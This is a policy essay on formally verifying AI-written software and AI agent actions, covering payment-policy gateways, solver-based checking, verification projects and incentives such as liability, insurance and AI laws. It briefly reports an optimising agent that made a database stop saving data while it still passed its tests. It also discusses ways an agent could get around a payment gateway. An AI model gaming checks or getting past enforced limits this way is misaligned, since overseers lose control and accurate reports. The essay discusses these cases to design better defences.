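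Suppose someone adds a second rule that permits all refunds. The solver finds a counterexample, such as a $9,000 refund to Delta Supplies, because one matching "permit" rule is enough to allow a payment. If none of the four payments in the table were refunds, the decisions on them would stay the same, so tests based on them would miss the problem. The engineers can fix this with a "forbid" rule that blocks every payment outside the list or over the limit.

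The solver can also expose a hidden assumption. If the engineers ask whether a single payment can exceed 5,000 dollars, the solver might return a payment of 12,000 on a day when the total so far is −10,000. The sum is 2,000, so the rule allows it. A negative total should never occur, but the rule doesn't exclude one.

Cedar skips any rule that produces an error, such as a sum too large for its 64-bit numbers. Skipping the only "permit" rule is safe because Cedar then refuses the payment, but skipping the new "forbid" rule may let the payment through. The engineers should therefore make the "forbid" rule check that both numbers are between 0 and 5,000 before it adds them.

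#### What the rules take for granted

Cedar doesn't store earlier payments, so another program has to supply the day's total. Suppose the total is 3,200 dollars and the agent proposes two payments of 1,500 at the same moment. If the gateway checks both before either changes the total, each appears to bring it to 4,700, but the agent spends 6,200 that day. The payment service must check and update the total in a single step, as in the earlier transfer between Alice and Bob.

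The agent must also have no way around the gateway. It could get around the rule if it had a browser already logged in to the company's bank, or permission to edit the list of payees. The Orange Book similarly required a security kernel to check every attempt to reach protected data. If these conditions are met, the company knows that no payment breaks its rules, but it still has to find out whether the payments were sensible.

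### Free-text advice

AWS sells a product called Automated Reasoning checks that translates ordinary English into logic so that a solver can check it. A customer supplies a rulebook, a language model translates it, and the customer reviews the result. When a chatbot later answers a question, a language model translates the answer and a solver compares it with the rules.

Suppose a rulebook allows parental leave only after 12 months of service, and a chatbot tells an employee with 10 months that she qualifies. The translation would record "10 months" and "qualifies", and the solver would find that they contradict the rule. But if the language model misread her starting date and recorded 13 months, the solver would reason correctly from a false fact and accept the wrong answer.

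AWS advertises "up to 99%" verification accuracy, which is a best case, not an average. In a November 2025 paper, Amazon researchers reported soundness above 99% on their benchmarks, meaning the system almost never declared a statement valid when it wasn't. When correctness matters most, the system translates each statement several times and checks that the translations agree.

A checker can have a high soundness score and still confirm very few correct answers. Suppose a chatbot gives 500 right answers and 500 wrong ones, and the checker approves five of the wrong ones, or 1 per cent. If it also approves 450 right answers, only about 1 per cent of its approvals are mistaken. If it approves only 50 right answers, about 9 per cent are mistaken, although its soundness hasn't changed. A customer therefore needs to know how many correct answers the system can confirm, preferably measured on the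 customer's own rulebook.

Much advice has no rulebook to check it against. A solver can check whether an investment is within a client's stated limits, but not whether the client will regret it. Similarly, in fact-checking, logic can show that a claim contradicts the evidence supplied, but not that the evidence is true. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods in fact-checking, found substantial work on the subject. It also compared five earlier surveys of fact-checking and found that none addressed whether the system giving the verdict could itself be verified.

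### The model and the software that runs it

For a small neural network, researchers can sometimes prove that slight changes to an input won't change the output. If a network labels a picture "stop sign", a verifier might prove that it gives the same label as long as no pixel changes by more than 1 per cent. This doesn't prove that the label is right. Large language models are far bigger, and nobody has defined "honest" or "harmless" formally enough to prove that a model is either.

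NIST (2026), the US standards agency, used a mathematical proof to argue that AI systems need continuous monitoring and updating. The proof extends Kurt Gödel's logic to AI. Gödel showed that any consistent formal system capable of basic arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Such general limits don't rule out useful proofs about particular systems. For example, no program can decide for every other program whether it will eventually stop, but Dafny routinely proves that individual programs do.

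The software around a model is more practical to verify. When a company rents out a language model, one graphics chip may process questions from several customers, and a fault could expose one customer's data to another. Keystone, a recently started project involving researchers at Imperial College London and EPFL in Lausanne, aims to build software for serving language models with machine-checked guarantees. According to *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026), ARIA, a British research funding agency, funds the project. In its call for proposals, ARIA argues that "speed from AI does not require trust in AI", since a proof checker can reject an AI's mistakes.

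*AI Security Priorities* (2026) ranks formal verification of security properties ninth in importance on its agenda. It presents proof as a defence against agents that try to exploit weaknesses in the systems they run on, one that can protect many components but can't eliminate every risk. For example, a perfectly isolated server can still run a model that gives dangerous advice.

### Who uses verification, and for what reason

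In December 2025 Kleppmann gave three reasons to expect formal verification to become mainstream. AI would make proofs much cheaper, people would need proofs to stop reviewing AI-written code themselves, and the precision of proof checkers would make up for the unreliability of language models. He expected the remaining obstacle to be cultural, because engineers would take time to realise that the methods had become practical.

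Keles, who had made a similar prediction that month, declared in November 2026 that AI had made formal verification mainstream. The evidence includes a sharp rise in start-ups, large proof projects, and public interest from developers of leading coding tools. This shows that the industry is paying attention, but not how many software teams now require a proof before release.

The best-known projects are at very different stages:

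| Project | Progress by early December 2026 | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 123 open-source libraries, by Anthropic and Theorem | Proofs finished for selected entry points | Defence against AI that finds and exploits bugs |
| Signal's encryption, by Google DeepMind | Proofs finished for a test program | Ruling out coding errors that weaken a sound protocol |
| zlib in Lean | Proof rechecked as AI agents change the code | Correct compression and safe optimisation |
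| Claude Agent SDK, by Anthropic | 16 proposed fixes, but no proof of the whole | Finding bugs |
| SymCrypt, by Microsoft | Verification of parts under way | Assurance for cryptographic code |
| WireGuard in Linux, by Galois and Math, Inc. | Announced | Showing that AI can verify deployed code at commercial speed |
| Keystone | Funded and recently started | Preventing service failures and data leaks |

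People wrote most of the code in the two largest finished projects, and AI wrote the proofs. Those projects are strong evidence that AI can verify software, but weaker evidence that companies verify the code AI writes for them. Many of the organisations in the table also develop or sell AI or verification tools, so they have reasons to take part that an ordinary software company lacks.

The WireGuard project would be a useful test of verification on existing code. Galois' *High Voltage* describes a plan to verify about 1,200 lines of the Linux kernel's version of WireGuard, which creates encrypted connections between computers. RAND, an American research organisation, conceived and funded the attempt through its Center for AI, Security and Technology. If it succeeds, it will prove that the code follows the WireGuard protocol and uses memory safely.

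#### Too much code for people to review

Kleppmann would rather have an AI prove its code correct than have people review it. He compares this to how programmers already trust a compiler without reading the machine code it produces. The comparison holds only if the specification covers everything a reviewer would look for. A reviewer may notice that a payment page is confusing or that a program stores data it doesn't need, even if the specification mentions neither.

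So far, companies have had more success using formal methods to assist review than to replace it. Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, had Claude Opus 5.5 describe the Claude Agent SDK, a toolkit for building AI agents, in Lean and sometimes TLA+. A few short prompts led to 16 proposed code changes that fixed bugs, including race conditions.

Tolmach and Klaus accept that the bugs were real but point out that the exercise doesn't prove the code correct, because Claude's description may not match the program. If the description is executable, they suggest comparing its outputs with the program's on generated inputs, as AWS does for Cedar. Engineers can also keep such a description for later testing, so it may be worth writing even if they never finish a proof.

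Similarly, the blockchain company Category Labs' AI models often missed bugs in ordinary review but found them when asked to construct proofs about the same code, according to Backlist's *AI-assisted formal verification of real C++ in the Monad execution client* (2026). One likely reason is that a proof has to cover every case, whereas a reviewer can skip one that looks harmless.

#### Attackers with AI

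Anthropic says it is verifying open-source libraries because AI-assisted attacks are spreading. In its October report, it argues that AI can now easily find and exploit the bugs in most software, so the usual defences are no longer enough.

This changes the adoption inequality in two opposing ways. A hidden bug becomes more likely to cause a loss, so a proof that removes it prevents more expected harm (Δp·L). But AI also makes bugs easier to find and fix without a proof, which leaves less harm for a proof to prevent. Proof has a clearer advantage where a single missed bug would be disastrous, because finding many bugs doesn't show that none remain.

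#### Faster changes

*Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards* (Lorica, 2026) reports the case that de Moura, Lean's creator, makes for verification. His argument depends less on fear of bugs than on his view that proofs act as guardrails, letting AI attempt optimisations engineers might otherwise avoid. The value of such faster or bolder changes is V in the inequality, and it also attracted Amazon's engineers to TLA+.

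In the Lean zlib project, AI agents repeatedly changed the code to make it faster and had to restore the proof whenever a change broke it. In one benchmark, the resulting code compressed 212 megabytes of files in 4.57 seconds, 21 per cent less than the 5.77 seconds a Rust version took. Other optimised libraries were faster than both, and the Lean version used more memory.

Lorica also describes an agent that sped up a database sixfold by making it stop saving data. The database still passed all its tests. Requiring a proof that saved data survives a restart would have blocked the change, but only if someone had thought to include that requirement in the specification. An agent optimizing for speed may sacrifice any property the specification omits.

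### Does most software have a specification?

Sceptics doubt that cheaper proofs will reach ordinary software, because such software often has no definite specification to prove it against. Mike Dodds titled his 2025 article for Galois *Specifications Don't Exist*. A shop's owners, for example, may not know how to combine a voucher and a discount until a customer complains, and they may change their minds next month. Their real specification is a mixture of old code, habits and opinions. If people had to settle every detail in advance, they would lose much of the speed that made AI coding attractive.

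Keles shares part of this doubt and compares software to a car. A database is like the engine, whose simple purpose engineers can define precisely, while a user interface is more like the seat, because no formula defines comfort. The closer software is to its users, the harder it is to define "correct". Keles therefore wants people to stop calling whole programs "formally verified" and to name the properties they have proved.

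Kleppmann accepts that writing specifications still requires expertise but considers it far easier than writing a proof by hand. AI can help translate between ordinary and formal language, though he acknowledges that some meaning may be lost. De Moura expects engineers to spend more time deciding what software should do. He also said in an October interview, *When AI Writes the Code, Who Proves It Works?* (Lorica, 2026), that two of the programs that check Lean proofs are now verified themselves. That strengthens confidence in the proofs but doesn't answer the sceptics, who object to the statements being proved.

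Engineers don't need a complete specification to prove something valuable. They can sometimes take a specification from existing material, such as a fuzzing harness, a published standard or an older version of the program. They can also prove that the program follows rules that rarely change. An online shop may revise its discounts every month, but its software should always charge each order only once and keep each customer's address private.

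This reply works best when the stable rules cover the most expensive failures. Suppose a shop expects to lose $100,000 a year to software faults, including $70,000 from double charges and leaked data. Proofs of a few stable rules could address most of that loss, even if the shop never writes a specification for its discounts. If $90,000 of the loss instead comes from confusing pages and badly chosen prices, the same proofs can save at most $10,000 a year, however cheap they become.

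## Which mandates and incentives could make verified AI output standard

Each industry that adopted formal verification had a strong reason to pay for it. Some of those reasons now apply to AI-written software or to the actions of AI agents, but others do not.

| Driver | AI-written software | Agent actions |
|---|---|---|
| Errors that are expensive to undo | Weak: makers can patch most code, though a patch can't recover stolen money or leaked data | Present: a payment or deletion may take effect before anyone reviews it |
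| Required tests that a proof could replace | Weak: they exist for aircraft and trains, but not for most software | Absent: no authority requires such tests |
| A regulator or buyer that demands proof | Absent, apart from a few specialised buyers | Absent |
| Faster or bolder changes | Present: AI writes code faster than people can review it | Present: enforced limits let an agent act without waiting for approval |
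| A maker that bears the loss | Weak: licences pass most losses to users | Present for the company that uses the agent, weak for the one that supplies it |
| Affordable proofs | Present for narrow properties | Present: a solver can quickly check a short set of rules |
| A clear specification | Weak: standards define some formats and protocols, but few ordinary applications | Weak: rules can define limits and permissions, but not good judgment |

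Proof was worthwhile in aviation and railways because an authority or buyer rewarded it, but most AI-written software has no such authority or buyer. The incentives for verifying agent actions are closer to those in cloud services. A company that lets an agent pay invoices usually loses its own money when the agent pays the wrong ones, and a few lines of rules can enforce a spending limit, so the company has reasons to use verification even without a new law.

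### A payment library before and after cheap proofs

Suppose a company sells an AI-written library that online shops use to charge customers' cards. The figures here are invented. A serious fault, such as charging thousands of people twice, would cost $20 million. Testing and review leave a 6 per cent chance of such a fault over the life of the product, and a proof would lower it to 1 per cent. Its licence disclaims most liability, so the company would bear only a tenth of the loss.

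| Term | Before cheap proofs | After cheap proofs |
|---|---|---|
| s·Δp·L (0.1 × 0.05 × $20 million) | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| T, testing and review saved | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| A, profit from sales that depend on proof | $0 | $0 |
| V, faster or bolder changes | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| **Total gains** | **$200,000** | **$200,000** |
| S, specification | $150,000 | $150,000 |
| P, first proof | $1,500,000 | $30,000 |
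| M, upkeep | $1,000,000 | $70,000 |
| **Total costs** | **$2,650,000** | **$250,000** |

Before proofs became cheap, the cost of the proof (P) alone was more than seven times the total gains. Even a company that bore the whole loss would have gained only $1.1 million from a proof that cost $2.65 million, so a law requiring the proof would have wasted money.

After the price falls, the proof costs $250,000, of which the specification is now the largest part. The proof is worth $1.1 million to the company and its customers together, but the company still declines because it would gain only $200,000 itself. Its gain is small because its share of the loss, s, is small. It would adopt verification if s rose above 15 per cent.

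Each row of the next table starts from the case where the price has fallen and makes one change. The table shows which term each instrument changes, but it can't rank the instruments because the sizes of the changes are also invented.

| Instrument | Assumed change | Gains | Costs | Adopts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule prescribing proof | A rises by $500,000, the profit at stake | $700,000 | $250,000 | Yes |
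| Certification credit | T rises by $100,000 | $300,000 | $250,000 | Yes |
| Public procurement | A rises by $100,000 | $300,000 | $250,000 | Yes |
| Safe harbour | The company owes nothing for faults that remain | $220,000 | $250,000 | No |
| Larger share of liability | s rises from 0.1 to 0.2 | $300,000 | $250,000 | Yes |
| Insurance pricing | Premiums reflect the existing s·Δp·L | $200,000 | $250,000 | No |
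| Public funding | S falls by $100,000 | $200,000 | $150,000 | Yes |
| Disclosure standard | A rises by $60,000 as buyers pay more for strong proofs | $260,000 | $250,000 | Yes |

### Prescribed proof, certification credit and public procurement

A rule that requires a proof, like Britain's 1991 defence standard, keeps products without one off the market. It is the strongest incentive in the table, but it also encourages suppliers to prove as little as possible.

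Suppose the rule leaves the specification to the company. A nearly empty specification and its proof cost $20,000 and lower the chance of a fault by only half a percentage point, which saves the company $10,000. If this proof brings no other savings, its net cost is $10,000, compared with $50,000 for the full proof. Choosing it saves the company $40,000 but deprives customers of $810,000 of expected protection. Rerunning the proof checker would not prevent this, so a regulator would have to write the required properties itself or employ people who can judge a specification.

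Certification credit worked for Airbus because aviation rules already required expensive tests. An authority could likewise accept proofs in place of some required tests for AI-written aircraft or railway code. There is less scope for this with a payment library, although companies that handle card data already have to pass security assessments under the card industry's rules.

Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, include formal methods among seven kinds of evidence for a safety case. They warn that traditional certification fits AI systems badly, partly because a supplier can update a model without the system owner's control. This is less of a problem for AI-written code, because updating the model doesn't change code it has already written. For an agent, an authority could certify the gateway and its rules but not the model.

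The authority would need to check that the proof applies to the installed version and that the remaining tests cover what the proof leaves out. Lee and colleagues propose a validator to examine safety cases and a registry to store approved versions, which would help with the first check. If the authority lets proofs replace tests too freely, it may remove tests that would have caught a mistake in the specification. On the British naval system SHOLIS, for example, tests found rounding errors that the proofs could not.

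Public buyers can ask for proof without imposing it on everyone else, as RATP did in Paris. They need engineers who can judge a specification and managers willing to reject a bid that fails. But American agencies often waived their security requirements in the 1980s. If the payment company expected buyers to waive the requirement half the time, A would rise by only $50,000. The gains from verification would then equal the costs, so the company would have no reason to do it.

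### Liability, safe harbours and insurance

Greater liability raises s, the share of a loss that the maker bears, and leaves makers free to choose how they prevent losses. The EU's new Product Liability Directive increases liability for some consumer harms. A court would have to establish which fault caused the loss and whether the specification covered it. Liability has little effect on a company that can't pay. If the payment company had only $500,000 of assets, it could bear at most 2.5 per cent of a $20 million loss, whatever share the law assigned to it.

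*The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) compares three responses to harm by AI agents: ordinary liability, immunity in return for measures such as outside audits and disclosure, and compensation without proof of fault. A no-fault fund could pay victims quickly, but it would encourage verification only if safer companies paid less into it.

A safe harbour gives immunity to companies that follow a stated practice. Ohio's, adopted in 2018, gives companies with a recognised cybersecurity programme a defence against some claims over data breaches. A safe harbour would save the payment company little. The company expects to pay $120,000 for faults without a proof (0.1 × 0.06 × $20 million) and $20,000 with one. Immunity would remove the remaining $20,000, which is less than the $50,000 gap. If the company bore half of all losses, immunity would be worth $100,000, but the proof would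 then pay for itself without it.

The law would also have to define which faults the immunity covers. Immunity only for faults that the proof rules out would give companies little protection, because those faults should hardly ever occur. Immunity for every fault would include failures the company chose to leave out of the specification, and the victims of those failures would recover nothing. A court or regulator would therefore have to judge whether the specification was strong enough to justify immunity.

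Insurers could turn an uncertain saving into lower premiums. The payment company's expected claims would fall from $120,000 to $20,000, so a well-informed insurer could charge it up to $100,000 less over the life of the product. The term s·Δp·L already includes this $100,000, so insurance adds nothing to the gains of a company that could pay its own losses. Insurance matters more for a small company that would go bankrupt if it had to cover its losses itself, because compulsory cover would make it pay for the risk in advance.

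American boiler insurers have inspected their customers' equipment since the nineteenth century. Kehne's *Encouraging Safety Through Insurance-Based Incentives*, an article about hazardous waste, sets two conditions for this kind of arrangement. Insurers must be able to monitor safety practices at reasonable cost and predict liability from those practices. Formal verification could help with monitoring because an insurer can rerun a proof, though the insurer would still need an expert to read the specification. Whether insurers can predict liability will remain doubtful until courts have decided some cases about verified software.

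Insurance can't replace liability, either. LawAI's *Liability and Insurance Comments* (2025) point out that AI companies have no reason to buy cover for harms they never have to pay for. If a new safe harbour protects them, even compulsory insurance stops reflecting the real risk. *Insuring emerging risks* (2025) recommends strict liability for some AI harms and compulsory insurance for some uses, and suggests lighter rules for demonstrably safer technologies.

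### Public money for shared libraries and tools

Public funding can lower S, P and M for many companies at once. The best-known current example is Safeguarded AI, a programme of the British research funding agency ARIA. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists a budget of £59 million.

In early 2024, ARIA originally planned for the programme to show that advanced AI could work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. It hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should operate only through "gatekeepers" whose safety people could verify. It also planned to fund a team to train specialised AI models for the work.

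ARIA cancelled that competition shortly before applications closed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explains that general-purpose models had advanced faster than he expected. He thought they would soon gain many of the necessary skills anyway, and that the competition would probably have ended without a winner.

His successor, Ammann, set out a new plan in *Safeguarded AI* in May 2026. ARIA moved £18 million from training models to open-source tools that let many AI agents build proofs in parallel and that help people audit the specifications. Ammann also thinks timely international agreement on gatekeepers is less likely than before. In terms of the adoption inequality, the programme now relies more on lowering the cost of proof and less on a future requirement for it.

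Dalrymple's leading candidate for a demonstration was a cybersecurity project, a verified firewall to protect connections between power grids, water systems and radar stations. These connections once used dedicated wires and now use the internet. HACMS, an earlier American defence programme, is a precedent. Ammann reports that its verified components, including the seL4 kernel, withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, one of them a helicopter.

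The programme is due to end in late 2027, and Ammann lists how its tools will be maintained after that as an open question. Another risk is that few people will use the verified software. According to astrangeattractor, developers spent ten years on miTLS, a verified program for secure internet connections, but it remains far less popular than OpenSSL. Its interface is different, so applications would have to be rewritten to use it. Before paying for a proof, a public funder should therefore check that the verified version works with existing programs, that a large user has agreed to install it and that someone will maintain it.

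The size of the target also matters. From limited data, astrangeattractor estimates that proof effort grows with the square of the code's length. SQLite, a widely used database with 156,000 lines of code, is about three times as long as Amazon's virtual-machine program Firecracker, so verifying it could take nearly ten times the effort. The estimate is based on human-written proofs and may not apply to AI-written ones.

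Public money may be better spent on shared foundations than on another isolated proof. Galois' *Formal Verification Has Become Essential* reports that dozens of incompatible formal descriptions of the C language exist, so proofs made with different tools rarely combine. A common description would save every later project some of the work of writing its own. Galois earns money from this kind of work, but the duplication is a real problem.

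### A disclosure standard for "verified"

A disclosure standard would help buyers tell a strong proof from an empty one. The payment company might have to state, "No order is charged twice. This holds for version 4.2 on x86 processors if the bank confirms each payment exactly once. Refunds are not covered." The standard could also require a digital fingerprint of the program, a list of the trusted base, the name of the checker and the results of planting bugs to test the specification.

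A regulator could confirm the fingerprint and rerun the proof automatically. Ammann stresses that outsiders need good reason to believe a proof is about the system in front of them. If the code is secret, zero-knowledge proofs might let its maker show that a valid proof exists without publishing the code, though Ammann says such methods need more work at this scale.

"Verification" already has another meaning in AI law. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) uses "independent verification" to mean an outside audit of a company's compliance, which involves no mathematical proof. A standard would have to distinguish the two meanings, or a company could pass an audit and advertise its software as verified.

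Buyers may still ignore the details, and a maker can choose to prove an impressive theorem about something that hardly matters. Security ratings under the Common Criteria had a similar weakness. A standard list of properties for each kind of product would make omissions easier to see. For payment libraries, the list might include never charging a customer twice, never altering an amount and never leaking a card number.

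### What current AI laws offer

None of the main AI laws requires formal proof, but each offers a way to recognise it.

| Law | Timing | Possible use | Does it mention formal proof? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Developers could promise proofs in their published safety frameworks | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | From January 2027 | The same, and a new state office can make rules | Not in its transparency and reporting duties |
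| Illinois' Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | Audits from 2028 | Auditors could check whether a developer kept such a promise | No |
| High-risk duties in the EU's AI Act | From December 2027 and August 2028 | Standards and guidelines could accept proof as evidence | No |

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies mainly to developers with revenue above $500 million that train the most powerful models. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and describe how they take account of national and international standards and industry best practice. If proof became an accepted practice for, say, the software that guards a model's weights, developers would have a reason to include it.

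A developer that breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million. A promise of proof in the framework would therefore be enforceable until the developer removed it, which it could do by publishing the change and a justification within 30 days. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which might cover an empty claim of proof on that subject.

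New York's duties are similar. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) requires large developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each part of their framework. The amendment cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act*). It also gives rulemaking power to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, the state's bank regulator (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). That office might eventually explain what evidence it expects.

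Illinois goes further and is the first state to require an annual independent audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor must have technical expertise and no financial interest in the developer, and must report whether the developer has substantially complied with its duties to publish and follow a framework. An audit could therefore confirm that a developer carried out the proofs it promised in its framework, but the law doesn't require the auditor to judge whether the framework promised enough.

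The EU has postponed its requirements for high-risk AI systems until 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems built into products, according to Leaseurope. The stand-alone group includes AI used in employment, credit assessment and critical infrastructure, according to the National Law Review. The AI Act requires risk management and testing, but not formal proof. FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) lists forthcoming European Commission guidelines on high-risk requirements, risk management and quality management, which could explain when proof counts as evidence. By August 2027, each member state must also have a working regulatory sandbox, where companies can try out AI systems under supervision. Authorities could use these sandboxes to practise judging specifications before any rule depends on their judgement.

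All four laws regulate AI systems and their developers, with little coverage of the ordinary software those systems write. The payment library contains no AI, so the AI Act's high-risk duties would not cover it. The three American laws concern single incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. A $20 million fault in a payment library, or a false invoice paid by an agent, falls far below those thresholds. Lawmakers who want verified AI output would probably do better to work through rules for payments, medical devices or product safety.

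### The case against a mandate

In early 2025, Romanosky and colleagues at RAND found that a panel of specialists was already sceptical of mandates. They used a Delphi study, in which panel members answer the same questions over several rounds and can revise their answers between them. The panel assessed 11 kinds of legal and policy measure against catastrophic harm from AI. It found most of them uncertain in desirability and feasibility, and its doubts about feasibility grew over the three rounds.

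The panel rated mandatory audits, mandatory safety standards and government restrictions on particular actors lowest, and voluntary standards and rewards for disclosure highest. The study suggests relying more on states and voluntary action, and recommends legal safe harbours for researchers. Illinois has since enacted a mandatory audit, so the measure is politically feasible in at least one state. It will be easier to judge whether it is desirable after the first audits in 2028. The panel didn't assess a requirement for formal proof, but that would also be a mandatory standard and would probably raise the same doubts.

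A mandate can create false assurance. Suppose the nearly empty proof lowers the chance of a fault in the payment library from 6 to 5.5 per cent. If shops then stop checking for double charges because the library is "verified", the average loss from a fault might rise from $20 million to $25 million. The expected loss would increase from $1.2 million to $1.375 million.

Small developers would also pay more relative to their revenue. A $150,000 specification costs 0.15 per cent of annual revenue for a company that makes $100 million a year, and 30 per cent for one that makes $500,000. The American AI laws use a revenue threshold to exempt smaller companies from their heaviest duties. A similar threshold would work poorly for software libraries, because volunteers with no revenue maintain some of the most widely used ones. A rule could instead apply to large companies that build products on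 a library, and let them share the cost of its proof.

Measures other than formal verification may remove many faults for less money. According to astrangeattractor, memory-safety errors cause about 70 per cent of security vulnerabilities. Languages such as Rust prevent most of these errors without a separate proof. At Google, memory-safety errors fell from 76 per cent of Android vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24 per cent in 2024 as engineers wrote more new code in such languages. AI also makes it cheaper to rewrite old code.

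These alternatives reduce the benefit of a proof. If a safer language and better testing cut the payment library's risk from 6 to 3 per cent, a proof that lowers it to 1 per cent prevents an expected loss of $400,000 instead of $1 million. The company would then adopt verification only if it bore more than 37.5 per cent of the loss, up from 15 per cent. The argument is weaker for double charges, because a program in any language can make them.

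Rules about methods also become outdated quickly. Faster AI progress overtook part of ARIA's first plan in less than two years, and a law is usually harder to change than a research programme. In the 1980s, American evaluators required proofs to use approved tools, which ran on a computer system that engineers were leaving. A rule could last longer if it specified the property to verify and the quality of evidence required, but let the maker choose the tool. It could also include regular updates modelled on California's SB 53, which requires a state department to review the law's main definitions every year.

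### Three packages

Different outputs are missing different terms, so no single requirement suits them all. The combinations below are more plausible than a general duty to verify AI-written code.

| Package | Contents | Plausible for | Most likely failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforced limits for agents | A policy check before irreversible actions, under contracts or sector rules, with liability for the company that uses the agent | Payments, deletions and access to customer records | The agent reaches the tool by another route, or the limits are too loose |
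| Shared foundations | Public money for specifications, proofs and upkeep, a preference in public procurement, and a disclosure standard | Encryption, file formats and network protocols | Nobody installs or maintains the verified version |
| Credit in regulated products | Acceptance of proofs in place of some required tests, with public experts to review specifications | AI-written code in aircraft, trains and medical devices | A weak specification replaces a useful test |

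Enforced limits on what AI agents can do could spread soonest, because the company using an agent already bears much of the loss, the rules are short, and nobody has to prove anything about the language model. A bank or an insurer could require such limits by contract, without waiting for legislation. The limits would still allow a foolish payment that falls within them, so they suit actions where capping the damage is useful even if it doesn't prevent every mistake.

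Shared libraries need public money because each user gains too little to pay for them alone. In the hypothetical case, a public specification for payment software would be enough to make the company adopt verification, even if its liability stayed the same. The disclosure standard would then stop a competitor from selling an empty proof under the same label. Governments would have to do more under this package, because they would have to keep paying for upkeep after the first success.

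Certification credit would reach fewer makers but could produce the strongest evidence, since an authority would examine each proof before people depended on the product. It would spread slowly because authorities would have to hire reviewers and approve tools, and because most ordinary software has no required tests for proofs to replace.

None of these packages would make proof standard for everyday applications or free-text advice. Greater liability there would more often lead companies to invest in testing, monitoring and human review, which would be sensible where nobody can write down what a proof should establish.
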